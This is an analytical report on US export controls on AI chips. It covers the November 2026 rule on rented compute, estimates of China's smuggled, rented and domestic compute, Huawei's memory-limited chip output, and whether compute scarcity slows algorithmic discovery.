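BIS announced its rule on rented computing power on 15 November 2026, posted the text on the 16th and put it into effect on the 19th. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments.

According to National Law Review (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same test applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms restrictions. Capacity counted towards the threshold includes the combined capacity of linked data centres and any capacity that a customer reaches through an intermediary.

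A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* gives the figure as roughly 750. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5 times as powerful, so about 300 of them reach the threshold.

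That threshold is small compared with existing contracts. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that was using around 2,300 chips of the B200's generation in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. INF Tech's cluster is about seven or eight times the threshold, and Tencent's is about fifty times. Tan considers even INF Tech's cluster large enough to adapt a frontier model but far too small to train one, so the rule covers a good deal of computing unrelated to frontier training.

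Suppliers must obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes the supplier knew about the Chinese customer. The rule also requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

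Earlier rules limited how many chips China could add but let companies keep those they had already bought. The new rule can also take away capacity that Chinese developers now use, because existing providers need a licence to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the providers' deadline as 17 February 2027.

How much capacity the rule takes away depends on decisions BIS has not yet made. It has promised to review applications case by case but has not given its criteria. It has also exempted computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos or products for users. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, whose main business is recommending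 videos. The rule also omits data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

A court might narrow the rule further. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology, and it had lobbied Congress for a law giving it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS apparently thought it needed the law.

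### Where China's compute comes from

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published the most detailed public account, with a central estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about an eighth of the world's AI compute. The table shows ChinaTalk's figures rounded, with legal purchases split into chips sold before the controls and chips that Nvidia and AMD sold within the limits afterwards.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
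|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases before October 2022 | 63,000 | see below | 2% |
| Legal purchases of chips just under the limits | 400,000 | see below | 14% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

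The range for all legal purchases is 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, the narrowest in the table, because Nvidia and AMD publish their accounts. Chips just under the limits make up about 86% of the legal total, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents. More than half of that comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which the H100-equivalent scale may undervalue. The scale may overvalue Chinese-made chips, because nobody outside China has established how well they perform against their specifications.

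A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates had wide ranges, and ChinaTalk does not expect the figure to be accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of the total. Chinese companies smuggle chips mainly because of the controls, which also give them more reason to rent chips abroad. Most of this 52% is therefore compute that the controls were meant to withhold but didn't, although some companies would have rented abroad anyway for ordinary commercial reasons.

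### Smuggling: the stock and the yearly flow

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods to reach this estimate.

For its export-side estimate, Epoch added up the chips cited in criminal indictments and press investigations, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Epoch reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

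On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers and got a median of 700,000.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the two methods' estimates. Its lower bound, 290,000, is higher than that of either method (180,000 and 230,000) because averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the range, as Epoch acknowledges. The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but both methods rely heavily on what journalists happened to uncover, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

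| H100-equivalents smuggled | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| During 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| During 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Total through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The yearly flow of smuggled computing power tripled in a year, and 2025 accounts for roughly three-quarters of the cumulative total. This is partly because smugglers moved to newer chips. By chip count, Epoch's estimate rises only from 169,000 to 280,000. The yearly flow is a better starting point for a 2026 forecast than the total, but it is still unreliable because prosecutors broke up several large operations in 2026 and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it could now track where its chips are.

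ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is well within Epoch's range, but the two are not independent because both build on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Trade statistics provide a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the mix of chips described in the largest indictment, about 180,000 H100-equivalents reached China through Malaysia alone. Some of those chips may already be in the list of known cases, so the figure supports the lower end of Epoch's range but is little evidence about the upper end.

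Estimates of smuggling's share of Chinese compute differ mainly because they use different totals. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of the compute physically in China. The Institute for Progress, as Hindustan Times reports, estimates a fifth of a total that also includes remote access. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch's in the April table gives 22%, close to the Institute's fifth, so the two estimates are consistent.

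### Rented compute

Estimates of how much computing power Chinese customers rent remotely are even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound is what would be left for Chinese customers after subtracting what American developers rent. According to the post, the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

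By November 2026, ChinaTalk's new model attributed about a fifth of China's compute to remote access, down from over a third in April. Rentals had grown to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 6 million for China. The share fell because ChinaTalk now counts far more compute of other kinds, partly because that compute grew and partly because the method changed. The Institute for Progress puts remote access at nearly a quarter. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites the institute's projection, published as the new rule came out, that the share will reach a third by the end of 2027.

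Rented chips matter more for frontier models than their share of all Chinese compute suggests, because these models require large clusters of good chips in one place. In ChinaTalk's model, rented chips make up about a third of the Chinese compute in such clusters. Chinese developers evidently managed to use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk had thought in April that distance would make the chips unsuitable. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November that six leading models from four Chinese developers bore signs of training on Blackwell chips (the B200's generation), which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

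Rented computing power was also growing quickly. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. That is more than Epoch's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled in two years. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would provide about as much computing power as the whole rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

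### From chips withheld to months of delay

The licence applications give a rough idea of how much more China would have bought. Sellers applied for licences covering 3.4 million chips in six months, and BIS approved 0.88 million, leaving 2.5 million unapproved, nearly as many as the whole April stock. Adding them would multiply China's compute by 1.9. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would shorten the lag by a little under three months, according to the formula in section 2.

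The estimate could be too high, because buyers who expect BIS to cut their orders may ask for more than they want, and Beijing would have blocked some of the chips. It could also be too low, because the applications cover only half a year and exclude Blackwell chips, which China's developers would presumably have preferred.

ChinaTalk estimates how much the remote-access rule will delay Chinese developers in reaching a given quantity of compute in large clusters. Every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The share it stops is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. That share depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks. In an invented example, the rule covers 90% of rentals, BIS licenses a fifth of those and 30%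 of the rest leaks. The rule then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about half, of rented compute, which adds between five and six months of delay, close to the six months in ChinaTalk's title.

Six months of delay in compute is less than six months of delay in capability, because algorithms continue to improve while the developer waits for chips. If the follower's compute grows c-fold a year and its algorithms improve a-fold,

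> capability delay = compute delay × ln c / (ln c + ln a)

If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, the six months shrink to three, or to a little over two if algorithms improve sixfold a year. ChinaTalk states that its model covers only compute, but readers could easily take the title to mean a six-month difference in capability.

Substitutes would reduce the delay further. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they would replace about half of the rented pool. Developers could also rent elsewhere, and a consultant quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule applies there too, so this would work only to the extent that BIS fails to enforce it. Enforcement is uncertain because, by BIS's own account, quoted by ChinaTalk, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote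 the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it.

### The first weeks after the rule

Some companies cut China off before they had to. Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. The Business Times reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, although the rule requires only a licence. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The rule may therefore withhold more computing power in its first months than it will once BIS starts granting licences.

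Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the rule would probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Executives seldom volunteer bad news on an earnings call, so his statement is fairly good evidence. Tencent expected little harm to its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can use Chinese chips to do it.

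Lau had been much more relaxed about the October 2023 rule. South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* reports him saying that Tencent had enough chips to develop its models, having placed the first orders for the H800. A stockpile can delay the effect of a ban on sales for a year or more, but it helps less when a company loses capacity it was already renting.

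The reports about start-ups come from anonymous sources and are harder to interpret. Zhipu (Z.ai) planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and missed the date. The new rule can't have caused much of the delay, since it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing providers 90 days. One of The Business Times' sources partly blamed American developers' safeguards against distillation, and thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

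Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A person who knows its operations estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. That would still be about a year after K3, which came out in July 2026, a year after K2. But Moonshot also released K2.5 between K2 and K3, and on the slower schedule there would be no intermediate model before K4.

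The rule will probably change which Chinese developers lead, as well as the gap between China and the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Hindustan Times contrasts them with DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. A six-month delay could therefore prevent a start-up from raising its next round of funding, whereas Tencent might lose some customers.

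Chinese developers differ in where they get computing power as well as in how much money they have. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. Moonshot is therefore exposed both financially and through its reliance on overseas data centres. Alibaba is exposed too but has other resources, including chips from its own subsidiary. A country's lag is measured by its best developer alone, so a rule that crippled Moonshot would add little to China's lag if Alibaba or DeepSeek were close behind.

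### Whether the controls are working

Supporters of controls argue that compute is the one input China lacks. The Atlantic Council says China has top researchers, a strong start-up scene, the same data as American companies and more than twice as much electricity generation as the United States, which leaves advanced chips as the only real American advantage. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Supporters believe controls work where the government enforces them, and they attribute China's progress to gaps in enforcement.

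Opponents of export controls point to the models Chinese companies have released despite them. The August 2025 Hindustan Times opinion piece *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* observed that Zhipu released one of the world's most competitive models about six months after Washington blacklisted the company, and that the model ran on only eight H20 chips. Kimi K3 strengthened the opponents' case a year later. Even Aqib Zakaria, who compiled ChinaTalk's April estimate, said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the release had left American AI circles a little afraid, after months of the United States pulling ahead.

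The eight H20s are weak evidence because they are what it takes to run the finished model, not to train it. Nvidia also designed the H20 to be legal, so its use shows where the limits were, not that limits can't work. Kimi K3 is a better example, but if DePue is right, Moonshot was among the companies training on Blackwell chips. The gap narrowed in 2025 and 2026, but about half of China's compute in that period came from smuggling and rentals, so the narrowing doesn't show what tighter controls would do.

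Chinese developers can keep up on benchmarks for some time by protecting training while their customers wait, so a narrow gap in capability doesn't mean they have enough chips. In mid-2025 the shortage affected users more than training, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K2 was painfully slow, and DeepSeek reportedly held back a model to avoid the same problem. In 2023 Tencent planned to start running its models on weaker chips and keep the strong ones for training.

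The two views lead to different predictions for 2027. If a lack of compute holds Chinese developers back and BIS enforces the rule, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind their earlier pace by more than Zhipu and DeepSeek do, and the training compute of Chinese flagship models should stop growing or grow more slowly. If training runs stop growing but the lag stays the same, the sceptics are right that developers can make up for missing chips. If the lag stays the same and training runs continue to grow, the controls have failed to withhold compute, and we learn nothing about whether compute matters. Distinguishing these outcomes requires estimates of training compute as well as benchmark scores.

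The comparison will be hard to interpret because safeguards against distillation, which affect both Zhipu and Moonshot, tightened at about the same time as the chip rules. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the safeguards' effects should show up sooner, in the updates between flagship models, while the loss of remote access should mainly affect the large training runs behind the flagships. Models released early in 2027 will also have trained mostly on capacity that their developers rented before the February deadline, so the first flagships to show the rule's full effect are unlikely to appear before the middle of the year.

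Chan's preferred test is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on Chinese chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, failed to complete the training and delayed the model. According to Singh, DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. If V5 arrives on time and is no further behind the frontier than its predecessors were, forecasters should expect future limits on Nvidia chips to have much less effect.

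## Whether export controls speed up domestic chipmaking

Chinese developers can replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's only if Huawei makes enough of them. Critics of export controls argue that the controls help Huawei expand production, because Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have to buy domestic ones. If the critics are right, controls lengthen China's lag now but shorten it later. However, the controls also restrict the machines and components that Huawei's suppliers need, so forecasters have to weigh the extra demand against the limits on production.

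### From lithography machine to finished chip

An AI chip consists mainly of logic dies, which are pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory dies, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Factories make both kinds of die on silicon wafers. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns with light, and other tools deposit, etch and polish the layers. A packaging company then joins the logic dies and memory stacks on a shared base.

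| Stage | Main Chinese companies | What the controls restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | SMEE | The most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light |
| Other chipmaking tools | Naura | Many American tools, but not all foreign equivalents |
| Logic dies | SMIC | Orders for advanced AI chips from foreign factories such as Taiwan's TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC | Imports from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
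| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Few of the bonding and alignment tools |

In *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony in favour of tighter export controls, Feith (2026) calls blocking China's access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines the controls' clearest success. Without these machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older ones, which is slower and more expensive. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware) cites a JP Morgan estimate that the Ascend AI chips SMIC makes for Huawei take about eight months from wafer to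 finished product, compared with three for similar processes at TSMC.

Large dies are especially hard to make on an immature process. If defects fall evenly across a wafer with density D, the share of dies of area A that escape them is

> yield = e^(−D × A)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, but only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. The low yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei cut its logic dies from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. At that defect density, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but the 950 has less processing power than the 910C.

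Chinese chipmakers can still buy a lot of foreign equipment. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese companies sell them tools, parts and servicing, and that American companies use loopholes such as exporting from offshore. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) describes a report on three leading toolmakers whose sales grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. Chinese buyers were probably stocking up because they expected controls, so the sales overstate how fast production can grow.

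The controls restrict packaging least. Most machines for hybrid bonding, which joins dies face to face, need no licence, and Huawei plans to use the technique to stack logic dies in its AI chips from 2030. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, earned 45% of its revenue in China by the end of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of that year. Stacking could eventually make up for some of SMIC's disadvantage in density, but Nvidia is likely to stack much denser dies two years before Huawei does.

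### The scarcest component sets the output

A chip needs all of its components, so the number of finished chips depends on whichever component runs out first:

> finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (usable memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two logic dies and eight memory stacks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips, but had memory for only 200,000 to 300,000, so more dies would not have raised output. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that the firm projected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would make two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs before packaging losses.

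Huawei has done better than this so far because Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls on them took effect. If Huawei got 80% of them and 20% of its packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, the stockpile was enough for about a million 910Cs. Huawei had used most of it by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026.

What happens next depends largely on CXMT's yield. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* puts it at 20% to 30% for HBM3E, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Hindustan Times reports that a fifth of CXMT's output of HBM3, the previous generation, is usable. The two reports may be describing the same product, because CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3 in tests.

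Raising the yield from 20% to 70% would multiply CXMT's HBM output by 3.5 without any new machines. SemiAnalysis also expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafers from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. If both happened, CXMT's HBM output would rise nearly twelvefold in two years. A forecaster who counts only factories or machines would miss the larger part of that increase.

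Huawei can also design around the shortage. Its Ascend 950PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory, which suits the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's prompt. The chip is worse at generating the answer, which needs more memory bandwidth.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's under median and deliberately aggressive assumptions. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compared China with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reported a much higher estimate from American officials.

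| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Chips in 2027 | Share of Nvidia's output, by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | – | – | – |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | under 3%, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – | under 4% in 2026 |
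| Institute for Progress | – | – | – | 1–4% of US output in 2025, 1–2% in 2026 |
| US officials | – | "a few million" | – | – |

The chip counts vary widely, but every source that estimates a share of compute puts it at 5% or less. Even the officials' figure for Huawei, three million 910Cs, would equal only about 2.3 million H100s, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, as many as in McGuire's aggressive case. But Huawei relied partly on foreign parts, so the total doesn't show that Chinese factories beat expectations. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory, and according to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

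Foreign parts still matter in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects, 750,000 are 950PRs with the slower memory and 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume and that CXMT's limited production of HBM3E is due only by the end of the year. If a chip takes another five months to finish, as Epoch AI assumes, many of the 240,000 will arrive in 2027.

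With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. That is slightly more than the 880,000 expected in 2026 with memory from all sources, because growth in domestic memory would mostly replace the foreign stockpile. The 2028 figure excludes chips with slower memory, so Huawei's total could be higher. In a very optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

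### A larger share of a smaller supply

Hindustan Times also cites a forecast from the bank UBS that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This can be consistent with the estimates above, because the 90% is a share of the chips China gets, and China could be getting a shrinking share of the world's chips.

Suppose the world makes 12 million H100-equivalents in a year, and China gets one million, including 400,000 it makes itself. Three years later, the world makes 90 million, and China gets two million, including 1.8 million it makes itself. Chinese factories now make four and a half times as much as before, and their share of China's supply has risen from 40% to 90%. But China's share of the world's new compute has fallen from 8% to 2%, and its share of world production has fallen from 3.3% to 2%.

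Blocking imports raises the domestic share even if Chinese factories make no more chips. The UBS forecast therefore helps predict how much influence Washington will keep over China's chip supply, but not how much compute Chinese developers will have.

### Did the controls cause the push for self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry well before the export controls of October 2022. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government will spend well over $150 billion on semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. Feith notes that China also built up its solar, battery and electric-vehicle industries, which never faced comparable American controls. Some of the HBM projects also began before the United States restricted HBM sales. XMC started building its production line in February 2024, ten months before those restrictions, although it may have been responding to the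 earlier chip controls.

The controls did bring Chinese chipmakers more customers. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, but every developer that has to use Huawei's Ascend chips helps Huawei find faults in its software. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, mainly by getting Chinese companies to adopt domestic equipment and products.

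More customers lead to more chips only if factories can expand. In 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs held back production. In a shortage, extra demand mostly raises prices at first, though the profits can pay for expansion later. Some of the money for expansion does not come from the controls. CXMT made $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, almost entirely from conventional memory, which is expensive everywhere.

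After Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect domestic suppliers. This is the best evidence about what would happen if the United States loosened its controls, and it suggests that American restrictions are not the only reason customers buy Chinese chips. McGuire had interpreted Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a tactic to get better chips. That explanation is less convincing now that Beijing has turned away most of the H200s too, although it may be holding out for Blackwells.

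The refusal is much weaker evidence about what would have happened without the controls imposed in 2022. Three years of controls may have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and without them it might have let companies keep buying from Nvidia for longer. So the controls probably sped up the shift to domestic chips, but lifting them now would not reverse it. Beijing is replacing American chips regardless of the controls, which undermines one argument for looser controls in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), that strict ones let Chinese chips replace American ones.

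Research on individual companies has produced mixed results. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites a study in which controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that companies the United States put on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, lost revenue, staff and assets. Both findings may be true, since a company could innovate more while shrinking.

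For AI in the next few years, the quantity of chips matters more. The 2.5 million H200-class chips that Washington had not approved by May 2026 equal nearly three times Huawei's expected output for the year. If Beijing would have allowed those imports, the controls deprived China of more compute than they added, even if they were responsible for every chip Huawei made. If Beijing would have blocked the imports anyway, the controls withheld less compute but also created less of the demand for Huawei's chips.

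The balance could change in the 2030s, when a larger Chinese industry might produce more chips than the imports it replaced. That depends largely on the controls on chipmaking tools, which slow the industry directly. The critics' argument would apply far better to a policy that blocked chip sales but let China freely buy the machines to make them than to the present one.

### Lost sales and American research

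The main evidence that lost Chinese sales have not slowed American chip research is CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, the study of thirty companies mentioned in section 1. It used earnings calls to identify which companies the controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after the controls. Spending rose by 68% at companies affected by the 2022 controls and by 27% at the others.

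The comparison can't show that the controls were harmless. The affected companies mostly sold to AI data centres, so they also gained most from the AI boom, and without the controls their spending might have risen by more than 68%. Government subsidies arrived at the same time. The study didn't examine revenue, and patent data after 2022 was not yet available. Two years is also short for an industry that plans its products several years ahead.

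*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, is more pessimistic. It uses a model in which lower revenue reduces research. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls*, losing the entire Chinese market would initially cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales and cut their research spending by 24%, or $14 billion. But full decoupling goes far beyond the AI chip controls, and the size of the research cut depends on the assumed link between revenue and research.

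That link is probably weak for AI chips while they are scarce. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing a Chinese customer mostly means selling to someone else. The Institute for Progress makes a similar point about production, arguing that H200s for China would use memory and factory capacity that Blackwells also need. Toolmakers are more exposed because China is a large part of their market. For now, the effect on when advanced AI first arrives is likely small, but it would grow if demand for AI chips fell or Chinese toolmakers began to win customers abroad.

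### Signs that the controls are losing their hold

The thresholds below are rough judgements. Most are well above current forecasts, so reaching one would mean Chinese chipmaking was improving faster than expected.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Sign that the controls are failing | Date to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM yield | 20–30% | 50% or more in volume production | End of 2027 |
| CXMT's wafers for HBM | 30,000 a month, projected | More than 100,000 a month | End of 2028 |
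| Huawei's H200-class chip, the Ascend 960 | Due in late 2027 | Hundreds of thousands shipped with Chinese dies and memory | End of 2028 |
| Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's | Under 4% | More than 10%, mostly from Chinese parts | End of 2028 |
| Lithography | No Chinese EUV machine in production | One making chips in volume | Before 2030 |

An earlier clue is whether CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, opens on time. Higher yields would matter most, because they could raise output within months, while a new lithography machine would take years to affect supply. Forecasters should also wait for teardowns before treating a new Huawei chip as evidence of self-sufficiency, since the 910C looked like a domestic success until a teardown showed otherwise.

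## Whether scarce computing power slows the discovery of better algorithms

The lag formula in section 2 treats compute and algorithmic progress as independent, so a developer that lost half its chips would keep its methods and go on improving them at the same rate. If losing chips also slows that improvement, chip controls delay developers more than sections 3 and 4 suggest, because developers are supposed to make up for the missing chips with better algorithms.

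Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, since they usually have to train models with and without a change to see whether it helps. They may also need computing power to benefit from those algorithms, because some improvements do little unless the model is large.

### What published innovations cost to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett studied how much computing power it takes to discover better algorithms. He catalogued 36 innovations in initial training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from earlier versions, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. Both models were among the best open ones when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail.

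For each innovation, he added up the arithmetic operations used to train every model in the original paper, including the comparison runs, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight Nvidia chips.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so checking that the answer is right doesn't require training a whole model. Some still need many chips at once. Tests of one method for splitting a training run across chips used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

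Barnett also found that about half of the innovations could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough chips already.

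| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original paper | Under the GPT-2 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | Yes |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 | Yes |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | Yes |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | No |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | No |
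| Multi-token prediction (first paper) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | No |

The innovations that would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap are mostly old, and none of the eight from 2024, out of 36 in total, would have fitted. Excluding the nine that needed almost no operations, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 operations and the median hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. He accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress.

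Export controls are far less restrictive than such limits. At the speed DeepSeek achieved when training V3, 1,000 chips would perform 10^24 operations in about five weeks, and ChinaTalk estimated China's stock in April 2026 at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A large Chinese developer could run any published experiment, and the controls can only reduce how many it runs.

### What the count leaves out

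That number may matter a great deal, because published papers describe the experiments that worked. Barnett says his totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, so they are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Researchers could have needed less than these totals, since with fewer chips they would have run smaller tests and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

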